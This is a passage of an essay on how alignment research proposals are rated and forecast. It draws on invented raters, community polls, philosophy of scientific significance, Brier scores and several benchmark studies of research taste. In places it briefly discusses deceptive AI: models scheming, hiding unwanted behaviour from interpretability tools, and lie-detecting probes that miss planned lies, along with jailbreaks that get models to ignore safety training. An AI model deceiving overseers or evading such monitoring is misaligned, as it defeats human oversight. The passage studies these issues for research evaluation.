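| Takeover Avoidance | It doesn't pursue undesirable effects in the real world | May harm, because a more competent system could scheme more effectively |

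Jha and colleagues trace the conflict to different threat models. Some harms come from incompetence, as when a system repeats the biases in its training data. Others come from systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, and reducing errors could make those harms worse. They also describe conflicts between the other concepts. For example, a recommender system that maximizes clicks, as its designers intended, is a success for Task Reliability even if it addicts its users.

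The disagreement over hallucinations can be about facts or values. Suppose a method does 0.5 points of good by reducing misinformation, but raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Ruth counts extinction as 100 points of harm, so for her the expected harm is 1 point and the method does more harm than good. Peter counts extinction as 20 points, so for him the expected harm is 0.2 points and the method is worthwhile. If the chance of extinction rose by only a tenth of a percentage point, Ruth would support the method too.

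Nobody can reliably estimate that increase. Jha and colleagues do not measure it, and they leave to later research the question of how much methods that reduce hallucinations also improve abilities useful for scheming. They accept that some projects, such as filtering training data, may serve several concepts at once. They make a good case that the concepts can conflict, but do not establish how often they do.

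They also conclude that no single ideal can unite the concepts, since an intervention can advance one and set back another. This seems too strong. A drug may cure an infection and damage the kidneys, but one concept of health still covers both effects. A single ideal of alignment could likewise have parts that sometimes conflict, though people would have to decide how much weight each part deserves.

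They also argue that such disagreements are not purely about values. Almost nobody wants AI to take over, they reason, so researchers who prefer another concept must find a takeover implausible, which is a belief about facts. Some critics clearly do. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom they quote, called the alignment problem "ridiculously overblown". But Peter wants to prevent extinction, gives it the same 10% chance as Ruth and still puts present harms first. Other researchers may think a takeover is likely but that they could do nothing to prevent it. Even if almost everyone wants to avoid a takeover, they may disagree about how much other good they would give up to do so.

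Alignment research can also create threats. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment methods are dual-use, because people can use them to control information as well as to make models safer, and that such misuse is already happening. A rater who expects governments to use a method for censorship may give it a low score even if she agrees that it would make models much easier to steer.

### What respondents to two polls disagreed about

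Two rounds of polls show how these differences combine in practice. For *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026), researchers at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) asked forum readers how far they agreed with a series of statements. CaML, which aims to make AI systems compassionate toward all sentient beings, ran a second round the following month and published the results in *What is the alignment community thinking*. Fourteen panelists answered 14 questions on an 11-point scale, and forum readers cast 1,444 votes on those questions and one more.

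One statement in the second round was that, at the margin, work on s-risks is more important than work on x-risks. S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and x-risks are mainly risks of human extinction. On a scale from −5 to +5, the forum readers averaged −1.2 and the panel +1.2. The panel's average is a poor guide to the field, because CaML had chosen mostly people who work on s-risks. The reasons that forum readers gave CaML are more informative than the averages, because people disagreed about the same statement in several ways:

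- One did not find any proposed scenario for an s-risk remotely likely. This is a low q.
- One was unsure whether a future in which humanity survives would be better than nothing, at least on a utilitarian view. This is a doubt about the w of preventing extinction.
- One doubted that much alignment work would reduce s-risks in particular, but would have put such work first if it existed. This is a doubt about p.
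- One would not count being trapped forever in mindless bliss as an s-risk, because it is not worse than death. This is about the word.

Other statements divided people in similar ways.

| Statement | Reasons on different sides | Mainly a difference over |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning AI to humans will avoid moral catastrophes to animals | Aligned AI serves its users' goals; aligned AI understands good and bad | The word "alignment" |
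| The same | Cheap meat substitutes will end factory farming; people will still want to eat animals | Facts about the future |
| Non-human suffering is neglected by the AI safety community | Neglected given how much suffering there is; overrepresented compared with most people's views | The word "neglected", and perhaps w |
| Most current evidence of misalignment is models playing a role | The worst cases don't look like role-play; role-play is all that models do | Facts about models, and the word "role-play" |

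Separating the meanings of a word does not always end the dispute. If everyone took "neglected" to mean neglected relative to the moral stakes, people who care about animals to different degrees could still disagree. Ozzie Gooen, a first-round respondent to Brazilek and colleagues, drew a similar distinction unprompted in response to the statement that a world with many competing powers would lose over 90% of the value it could otherwise preserve. Gooen thought humanity might well settle for an outcome with 90% less value than the one he considered best, but he called that "very much a values question", separate from whether power would be divided.

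One second-round statement that bears directly on the probe was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behavior from interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model. CaML found that 84% of the forum readers agreed, while the panel was almost evenly split. One panelist thought it would happen only if developers put strong training pressure on the models or gave them a lot of influence over training. Someone who expects models to hide their deception should give the probe a lower p, whatever they think of the threat. But one forum reader agreed with the statement because they thought hiding would almost certainly succeed at least once, whereas CaML had meant full disagreement to signal confidence that the tools would catch nearly all deception. Some of the 84% may therefore have agreed because they read the statement differently than CaML intended.

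The comments show that all these kinds of disagreement exist, but not how common each is, because few voters explained their answers. CaML also could not distinguish respondents who chose the middle of the scale after careful thought from those who had no idea.

Researchers disagree about the term "alignment research" too. One definition covers work that studies how models behave in the worst case, or that tries to understand their cognition as well as their behavior. Another covers any work whose main goal is to make AI systems aligned. The invented paper meets only one of the first definition's two criteria, because the probe reads a model's activations but the 94% is an average over ordinary test questions. Whether it fits the second definition depends on why its authors wrote it. If Ruth calls the paper alignment research and Peter doesn't, they may just be using different definitions.

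There could still be factual reasons to prefer one definition. Focusing on the worst case makes sense if the greatest danger comes from rare behavior that a model shows only when it expects to go undetected. Researchers have also found it hard to define the field by its benefits, because they disagree about which threats are likely. Those who think alignment is very difficult tend to regard more of the existing research as useless or even harmful.

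### Does importance always depend on someone's interests?

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks importance is relative in this way throughout science. In *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he holds that scientists seek significant truths and that significance is "thoroughly context-dependent". Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, explains Kitcher's comparison with maps. A subway map leaves out hills and distorts distances, so it helps people change trains but is useless to a hiker. No atlas could serve every purpose. Similarly, there are endless truths about where things are in an office, and hardly any are worth discovering. Kitcher still thinks that people's interests affect only which truths are worth having, not which claims are true.

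On Kitcher's account, most questions inherit their significance from other questions. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, gives the example of syphilis. Researchers once studied how cases varied with climate and season, hoping to find clues to the cause. After researchers discovered the bacterium that causes the disease, those studies no longer mattered much, although people cared about health as much as before. The probe could lose its importance in the same way if researchers found a training method that reliably stopped models from lying. The theorem would still be correct, and preventing catastrophes would be just as valuable.

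Kitcher thinks the chain ends in practical goals or natural curiosity. A child who looks up at a fossil *Tyrannosaurus* wants to know what dinosaurs were like, even if the answer has no use. Brown considers curiosity a weak foundation. Kitcher rejects other proposed aims of science, such as finding the laws of nature, by asking what would be valuable about achieving them, and Brown thinks Kitcher has little to say when asked the same about satisfying curiosity. Brown also thinks Kitcher leaves out the significance that problems have within scientific practice.

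Other critics hold that some research matters whatever anyone's goals are. The physicist David Goodstein, who reviewed Kitcher's book for American Scientist (2002), rejected Kitcher's proposal that research priorities should match what citizens would choose after learning about the options and one another's needs. Goodstein argued that choosing important problems takes scientific taste and has nothing to do with democracy. He recalled Richard Feynman's view that a problem is important if its solution also sheds unexpected light on other problems. The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout, whom Magnus discusses, think that truths about the structure of the world are valuable in themselves. On their view, physicists had a reason to look for the Higgs boson even if it never proved useful.

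Magnus points out that a truth can help people discover more truths and still be unimportant, because those further truths might be trivia. Feynman's test therefore works only if the other problems matter. Bishop and Trout avoid this difficulty by saying that some truths matter in themselves, but Magnus notes that they give no argument that this value is objective.

Kitcher has not shown that they are wrong, either. In *Organizing Inquiry*, he describes a view he calls objectivism, on which some ends are worthy whatever people prefer, and there is a right way to balance the present against the future. He sets it aside because he doubts that anyone can say what is good for a person without considering what that person would want on reflection, or find an objective way to add up the good of different people. These are serious difficulties, but objectivism could be true even if nobody has overcome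 them. If it is true, Ruth and Peter's question about future people has a correct answer, as moral realists would expect.

Raters can account for this kind of value by adding a term to the formula. Suppose the probe would show how models represent truth, and that knowledge would be worth v even if the threat never existed. The promise of the research is then p × (q × w + v). If v is 1 for both raters, the value of success rises from 10 to 11 for Ruth and from 2 to 3 for Peter. A fund whose only purpose is to prevent catastrophes can ignore v, even if Goodstein is right that such knowledge matters regardless of what people want.

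## Promise is partly a forecast

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which depends on whether the evidence entitles scientists to treat it as true, from pursuing it, which depends on whether it deserves further work. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, point out that the two judgments often differ. For example, social scientists still study Schelling's model of segregation, although they know it grossly distorts how people choose where to live. A reviewer of the invented paper can likewise doubt statement 4, that the probe would work on much more capable models, and still agree with statement 6, that the direction deserves more funding.

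A project that will probably fail can be worth pursuing if success would be valuable enough to justify the cost. Suppose Ruth thinks a plan to extend the probe to more capable models has a 10% chance of success, and she values success at 100 points. For the same money, she could fund a project with a 90% chance of producing 5 points. The expected values are 10 and 4.5 points, so she should fund the plan to extend the probe, even though she expects it to fail.

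Failure can also teach people something. If a careful test showed that the probe fails on stronger models, companies would at least know not to rely on it. Duerr and Fischer give the example of the Large Hadron Collider, from which physicists expected to learn a great deal whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. Philosophers have applied Laudan's distinction mostly to theories, but Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* extends it to experiments like the collider's, which can shape a field's research for decades.

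Reviewers may not notice which question they are answering. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues from cases in astronomy, geology and biology that when scientists seem to disagree about which theory is currently better, they often disagree instead about which will be better later, or which addresses the more significant questions. If Peter calls the probe paper weak because he distrusts the 94%, and Ruth calls it strong because she thinks others could build on it, they may not disagree.

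### Risk and variety

Judging a project's promise includes forecasting whether it will succeed. That forecast is the p in p × q × w. Two funders can agree on all three numbers and still choose different projects.

One reason funders who agree on the forecasts can still choose different projects is their attitude to risk. A safe project might have a 90% chance of producing 10 points of good, and a risky one a 10% chance of producing 90. Both have an expected value of 9. A funder who wants to be fairly sure of some progress will choose the safe project, and one who hopes for a breakthrough will choose the risky one. Neither has made a bad forecast. According to standard decision theory, the cautious funder must value 90 points at less than nine times as much as 10 points. Some philosophers think she could value them at exactly nine times as much and still reasonably choose the safe project,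 because she gives extra weight to the chance of ending up with nothing.

A project's contribution also depends on what else the funder supports. For example, three projects to build lie-detecting probes might each have a 30% chance of success. All three depend on models representing truth in a simple form, so they will succeed or fail together. Three other projects might use unrelated methods and each have a 25% chance.

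| | Three probe projects | Three unrelated projects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each succeeds | 30% | 25% |
| Chance of at least one success | 30% | 1 − 0.75³ = 58% |
| Expected number of successes | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Each probe project is more likely to succeed than any of the unrelated projects, but the probe projects might all fail together. The funder should therefore choose the unrelated projects if one working lie detector is enough, and the probes if a second and third success would be worth as much as the first. Whether the projects would fail together is a factual question. How much a second success would add is also a factual question once she has a goal. Reviewers who rate one proposal at a time don't answer either question.

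Lichtenstein notes that Thomas Kuhn saw disagreement among scientists as a way for a community to spread its risk, because scientists who disagree pursue incompatible theories at the same time. This gives funders a reason to support a project they think is slightly less promising than their favorite.

### Can 0.3 be the right answer?

Once people have defined success, there is a fact of the matter about whether a project succeeds. It is harder to say whether a probability was right. If Ruth gives a project a 0.3 chance of success and it succeeds, she hasn't necessarily made a mistake. People want to know whether 0.3 was the right number given the evidence she had.

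Philosophers disagree about whether there is a right number. According to the uniqueness view, a body of evidence supports at most one degree of belief in a claim. If Ruth says 0.3 and Peter says 0.6 on the same evidence, at least one of them has misjudged it. According to permissivism, the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational degree of belief, so Ruth and Peter may both have judged it well.

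Defenders of uniqueness ask why Ruth should trust her 0.3 if she thinks 0.6 would have been just as reasonable. They argue that she might as well have tossed a coin to choose between them. Permissivists can reply that Ruth isn't choosing at random, because her number follows from her starting assumptions, and that reasonable people may start from different ones.

For example, Ruth might treat a new kind of probe as if she had already seen it succeed once and fail once. Peter, who is more skeptical, treats it as if he had seen one success and nine failures. They then watch one real test, and the probe succeeds. Ruth now counts two successes in three tests, so she puts the chance of another success at 67%. Peter counts two in eleven, so he puts it at 18%. If they had instead watched 100 tests with 30 successes, Ruth would say 31/102, or 30%, and Peter 31/110, or 28%.

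Two forecasters' starting assumptions hardly matter after 100 tests, but they matter a great deal after one. Forecasts about new research directions usually rest on very little evidence. A defender of uniqueness must hold that at most one of the two starting points was rational, even if nobody can say which. A permissivist can accept both as rational and still reject some forecasts. On either view, someone who watched 70 of 100 tests fail and put the chance of success at 90% would be making a mistake.

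Duerr and Fischer also allow for rational disagreement about what is worth pursuing, but partly for a different reason. They think competent judges may differ in how much weight they give to a theory's simplicity or its power to explain, as long as each judge does so consistently across cases. Such judges could agree on every probability and still rank the projects differently.

### Comparing forecasters

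People can compare forecasters without settling this dispute. A common method is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average of (f − o)² over all the projects, where f is the probability that the forecaster gave to success, and o is 1 if the project succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better.

| Project | Succeeded? | Ruth's forecast | Ruth's (f − o)² | Peter's forecast | Peter's (f − o)² |
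|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | No | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| C | No | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| D | Yes | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| E | No | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | | | 0.108 | | 0.180 |

Ruth did better overall, although Peter did better on project D. Someone who said 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25.

Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If Ruth believes the chance is p but reports f, her expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f = p.

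Five projects are too few to show which of two forecasters is better. Suppose every project has a 30% chance of success, one forecaster always says 0.3, and the other always says 0.5. After five projects, the worse forecaster will have the better score 16% of the time, and the two will tie 31% of the time. After 50 projects, the worse forecaster will have the better score only about 5% of the time.

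Funders also learn little about the projects they turn down. If a reviewer persuades a panel to reject a project that would have succeeded, the mistake never affects the reviewer's score. Researchers can avoid this problem by using ideas that have already been tested, or by paying people to test every idea.

### Predictions checked against results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods that a conference paper had already compared, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. They wrote descriptions of the methods that left out the results, and counted the method that won on more benchmarks as better.

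Wen and colleagues asked 25 researchers in natural language processing to pick the better method in each of 45 pairs, with five people judging each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about chance. Using only the best researcher on each topic, whom the team identified afterwards from the same results, raised this to 60%. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 older pairs, and that could search the literature, got 64.4%. That was only seven more pairs than the majority got right, but the model was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs. Without the training, it did little better than chance.

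The researchers agreed with the majority on their pair 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people tossed coins. They shared only a weak view of which methods would win, and it was no more accurate than guessing. They took an average of nine minutes on each pair, so researchers who studied a proposal for days might do better.

Wen and colleagues also tested the model on unpublished ideas, each compared with an existing method. It was right on 21 of the 33, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is weaker evidence than the result on published ideas.

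Newer models can make some predictions of this kind without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to programs for tasks such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time. It was worse at predicting the size of the effect. Its predictions explained about half the variation in the results and tended to underestimate large effects.

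### Ratings before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas that reviewers had already rated. They randomly assigned each researcher one idea. Of the 43 ideas, 24 came from a language model and 19 from human experts. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then rated the papers from 1 to 10.

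| Average rating | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas were rated higher than the human ideas before the experiments and lower afterwards, though the final gap was small enough to be due to chance. The early ratings also poorly predicted which ideas within each group would do well. The two rounds of overall ratings correlated at −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. These correlations are imprecise because there were so few ideas, and the true correlation for human ideas could be moderately positive.

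The reviewers' comments suggest one reason the early ratings were poor forecasts. Some reviewers rated the ideas assuming they would work. One called the outcome hard to predict, then wrote that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. That reviewer judged how valuable success would be but largely left out how likely it was, so an editor would have been wrong to read the rating as a measure of promise.

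The second round of ratings was also an indirect measure of success. Reviewers of the finished papers found weak comparisons and poor metrics that the first reviewers had overlooked, so they were judging the execution as well as the idea. Novelty ratings for AI ideas fell by a point, although a disappointing experiment doesn't make an idea less new. Reviewers may have looked more closely in the second round, or the poor results may have lowered their opinion of everything else.

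### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers also have to choose experiments during a project, when they can learn from earlier results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The person or model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one advanced chip. At least two of the 24 human experts tried each problem, and *TasteVal* used the best human attempt as the standard.

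The compute multiplier compares how much computing time experts and models needed to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it made better use of its experiments than the best experts did. TASTE instead scores models by how often they agree with experts, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose points when it disagreed with them.

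Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from these attempts. The best models were about halfway in accuracy between repeating the last score and the most accurate forecast that random variation would allow.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so the results don't show whether a model could tell which problems are worth solving. The models could also check how well they were doing after each experiment. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried the harder version. But alignment researchers often work without a reliable score, so a model's lead on TasteVal may be larger than its lead in alignment research.

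### Citations as a stand-in

Researchers can check whether one method beats another on a benchmark within days or weeks, but it may take years to find out whether a line of research did any good. Some studies therefore test whether models can predict something easier to count.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and measure impact by expected citations. They trained models on the titles and abstracts of about 720,000 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period. Their best model picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, and in 83.1% of 904 pairs from 2025, later than the papers it was trained on.

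This is an impressive forecast of citations, but it differs from a forecast of promise, partly because the papers were already finished. An abstract usually reports what the researchers found, so the model did not have to predict whether the project would work.

Second, citations show how much other researchers use or discuss a paper. That makes them a reasonable measure of importance in Peter's original sense, which was influence on other researchers, but a much worse measure of how much good a result would do. A paper showing that lie-detecting probes fail could stop a company from relying on one and still get few citations. Counting how quickly citations arrive might be even less fair to work on future systems, because it would favor methods that others can use at once.

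Tong and colleagues compare citations to the joint verdict of Hume's good critics, but anyone who publishes a paper can add to a citation count, whereas Hume's critics had to be practiced and free of prejudice. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) cites earlier research on science which found that citation measures reflect authors' visibility and journals' prestige more than the quality of the work.

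Trehan and Chopra instead used the next steps that authors recommended in their own papers. They showed eight models a project's results and two possible next steps, the authors' and one from a similar paper. The models consistently chose the authors' step in 45% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs. In a small pilot on 23 of the pairs, people chose the authors' step 61% of the time. Trehan and Chopra describe the results as a record of the models' preferences and do not treat the authors' choice as correct.

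### What a community did next

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents' research proposals with the choices of whole research communities. The researchers gave the agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then checked how often the proposals shared a problem, motivation, approach or research plan with papers published in 2026. The human papers also differed a great deal from one another, so the researchers used the overlap among those papers as the human level. On average, the agents' proposals overlapped with the human papers 18% as much as the human papers overlapped with one another.

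This measures how well the agents anticipated what researchers would do, and researchers can neglect a good idea for decades. Duerr and Fischer describe how research on general relativity stagnated between about 1925 and 1955, when most physicists worked on other things, and then revived. In a test like IdeaTaste run in 1930, a proposal to work on general relativity would probably have scored badly. In alignment, a proposal can match many later papers because companies are hiring people to work on that topic, whether or not the work makes AI safer.

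Zhong and colleagues anticipated this objection and asked experts to review some of the proposals without knowing who had written them. The experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no 2026 paper shared, which suggests most of these were weak rather than neglected. This is some evidence that the measure tracks quality. But the experts may share the preferences of the community whose choices the test rewards, and they rated proposals that nobody had carried out. Si and colleagues found that such ratings poorly predicted how the work turned out.

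A model could therefore do well on any of these tests by learning what researchers tend to cite or work on. Its predictions would help a funder see which topics will be popular. To show that they also help her choose promising alignment projects, someone would have to compare them with results she cares about, such as whether a safety method worked.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Scoring a forecast about statement 4 requires knowing which of the more capable model's answers were lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

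They compare the problem to interpreting a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets it outside, or it may understand what its owner will think. One could look for evidence by checking whether it gives up when the owner is clearly skeptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably responding to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A probe that detects this response may miss lies that a model plans.

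Ruth and Peter could forecast results that will be known sooner, such as whether the probe will work on the next model a company releases, or whether another team will get 94% again. After 50 such forecasts, their Brier scores would give some indication of who predicts results like these better. It would be reasonable to give that person's view of statement 4 more weight, but the skill may not carry over. Someone who is good at predicting how probes do on today's models may be wrong about models capable enough to hide what they are doing.

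Statement 6 depends on forecasts too, including what researchers would do with the extra money. Smith and colleagues think the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception is the lack of good test cases. If they are right, spending the next grant on test cases may do more good than spending it on another probe. Peter could accept this and support the grant even if he gives the probe only a 10% chance of working. Ruth could accept it too and still prefer to spend the money on an unrelated method, because she wants a more varied portfolio.

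They may never find out whether the grant was a good idea. If a company uses the probe on a very capable model for years and it never detects a lie, the model may have been honest, or it may have lied in ways the probe could not detect.

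## What researchers disagree about when they rate work

Ruth and Peter are invented, so they can explain exactly why they disagree. Real raters usually leave a score and a few comments. For TASTE, Baig and colleagues also had researchers explain their scores to each other and recorded the conversations.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety rated 135 research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. A typical prompt described a problem, such as defenses that do well on tests but fail against new attacks, and asked what research would help. The raters had to imagine they were mentors choosing four-month projects for an Anthropic fellowship. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time alignment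 researcher). They also rated their confidence on each prompt as weak, medium or strong.

Four researchers first scored the proposals for each prompt alone. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took two proposals that one researcher had scored differently and checked whether the researchers in the other pair, who hadn't heard the first researcher's discussion, preferred the same one. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

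| First researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The main result is that agreement rose from 53% for all ratings before discussion to 68% for strong-confidence ratings after it. Discussion alone did not produce the rise, since agreement across all ratings fell slightly. The 68% is based on only 58 comparisons, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 80%, and the difference between 59% and 68% could be chance.

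If the improvement is real, it may be because the discussions corrected errors. It may also be because they changed who felt confident. A researcher who heard a good objection may have stopped reporting strong confidence, which would leave the easier cases in that row. The number of strong-confidence comparisons did fall, from 70 to 58.

Baig and colleagues also tried averaging each confident researcher's first score with the partner's first score, ignoring the discussion. Averaging cancels out some random error, so it should have raised agreement if carelessness was the main problem. Agreement was 57%, no better than the 59% without averaging. This suggests the conversations supplied something neither score reflected, such as a paper that one of them hadn't read. But the 57% comes from just 44 comparisons, so this is weak evidence.

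Agreement was low partly because the proposals were close in quality. The team had narrowed 80 drafts for each prompt down to three, and 72% of the scores were 2 or 3. Agreement rose from 68% to 83% when the first researcher's scores differed by at least two points, though this is based on only 18 comparisons. The finished benchmark uses only pairs with a gap that large, most of them from different prompts, and the 77% estimate of human agreement is for those pairs. One researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, so a model that does well on TASTE may be matching that one researcher's taste.

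### The causes of 129 disagreements

Claude Fable 5 summarized the 129 recorded disagreements, drew up a list of causes and assigned each disagreement a main cause. The causes can be sorted by whether the researchers were arguing about something with a right answer.

| Main cause | Share | How it might arise between Ruth and Peter | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Peter overlooks the paragraph on leaked labels | Mistake |
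| One didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% | Ruth hasn't seen a paper that already tested this probe | Mistake |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | The paper doesn't say which models gave the answers | Unclear wording |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% | A funder asked for "monitoring tools", and they differ on whether a probe is one | Unclear wording |
| They had different empirical expectations | 23% | Ruth expects the probe to work on more capable models | Open factual question |
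| They valued or weighted the criteria differently | 21% | Peter lets novelty count for more | Possible value difference |
| Other | 19% | | Unclassified |

By this count, 26% of the disagreements came from mistakes and 23% from open factual questions, so about half concerned something with a right answer. Another 11% came from unclear wording. Cooper and colleagues found something similar for LMCA, where raters who still disagreed after discussion had most often read a critique differently.

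The percentages are rough. If the 129 disagreements were a random sample, the 21% and the 23% would each have a margin of error of about seven points, so the study can't show which of those two causes is more common. The same model wrote the summaries and classified them, so an error in a summary would carry over into the classification.

It also had to choose one main cause when there may have been several. In the one example that Baig and colleagues describe, two researchers discussed a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) leave detectable traces. One liked it as a simple first step. The other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal, citing research that found jailbroken models sometimes lie. They seem to have weighted novelty differently, but the first researcher also said she hadn't seen relevant papers, so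 either could be the main cause. They agreed to disagree, although the first researcher ended up giving both proposals a 3.

Some disagreements may also belong in a different row. Raters had instructions to ignore how well a proposal answered its prompt, because all the proposals answered theirs well enough. A researcher who marked a proposal down for answering its prompt poorly arguably made a mistake, whether or not the prompt was clear.

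Finally, the shares describe why the researchers' first scores differed. A short conversation can clear up a misreading much more easily than a difference in priorities. If discussion had removed every disagreement in the first four rows and none of the others, the share due to criteria would have risen from 21% to 33%.

### How much of it was about values

The 21% covers researchers who judged a proposal's importance, tractability or novelty differently, or who combined these judgments differently. Only some of these differences are about values.

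Tractability is how feasible a project is. Whether two people could finish it in four months is a factual question. Novelty depends on which papers already exist and how different an idea must be to count as new. Importance depends on how likely a threat is and how much preventing it is worth.

The remaining source of disagreement is criterion weight, which is how much one criterion counts in a rater's overall score. Even a difference in weights can be factual if the raters share a goal. The instructions asked for ideas that would help make "Transformative AI go well". If two researchers agree on what that means, but one favors novel projects and the other favors safe ones, they may disagree only about which kind helps more. Their values differ if they disagree about what going well means or how much risk of failure to accept.

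So values could account for almost none of the disagreements, or for as many as 40% if all of the 21% and all of the unclassified 19% came down to values.

Baig and colleagues gathered some indirect evidence about the weights the researchers used by asking five models which proposal in each benchmark pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The researchers tended to prefer proposals the models considered more novel (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) and less tractable (−0.29 to −0.42). The models' judgments of importance correlated only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23) but strongly with the models' own choices (0.56 to 0.83).

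The researchers may have cared a great deal about importance and judged it differently from the models. The instructions said somebody would adjust the scope of each project later, which may also explain why low tractability did so little harm. But if the models give importance more weight than the researchers did, they lose points on TASTE for that difference as well as their errors.

### Correct criticisms and significant ones

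TASTE's overall score combines judgments that other studies separate. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*) asked 45 scientists to rate individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists first marked each criticism as correct or not correct, then rated the correct ones as significant, marginally significant or not significant.

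For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same criticisms, 908 in all. The two scientists agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. On the 743 criticisms that both marked correct, they agreed on significance 59.9% of the time.

We would expect this if correctness is factual and significance depends partly on priorities. Two of the criticisms show the difference. One AI reviewer complained that an air pollution paper had failed to correct a known bias in climate models. A scientist pointed to the equation that corrects for it, which anyone with the paper can check. Another AI reviewer complained that a particle physics paper omitted details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing, but called the complaint irrelevant because CERN, the laboratory that ran the experiment, keeps them internal. Someone who thinks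 physicists ought to publish such details could agree with the scientist on every fact and still call the criticism significant.

However, scientists had to mark a criticism as not correct if they had the slightest doubt about it or if it wasn't clearly stated. Two scientists could therefore rate the same criticism differently because one was more cautious or found it vague. The papers also came from the physical, biological and health sciences, so the figures may differ for alignment research.

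### Why two statistics give opposite impressions

The 85.8% agreement is not much higher than chance would produce, because the scientists marked most of the criticisms correct. Of the 908 criticisms, both scientists marked 743 correct and 36 not correct, and they split on the other 129. On average, each scientist marked 88.9% correct. If they had labeled criticisms at random in that proportion, they would have agreed about 80% of the time, since 0.889² + 0.111² = 0.803.

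Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.858 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.28

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. It can be negative even when raters mostly agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of how well software extracts legal reasoning, two annotators gave the same score 78.6% of the time on one measure, but their kappa was −0.11.

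Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different Pₑ. As *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) explains, one multiplies each category's share of the ratings by one minus that share, adds up the results and divides by the number of categories minus one. With two categories, this gives 2 × 0.889 × 0.111 = 0.197. So:

AC1 = (0.858 − 0.197) / (1 − 0.197) = 0.82

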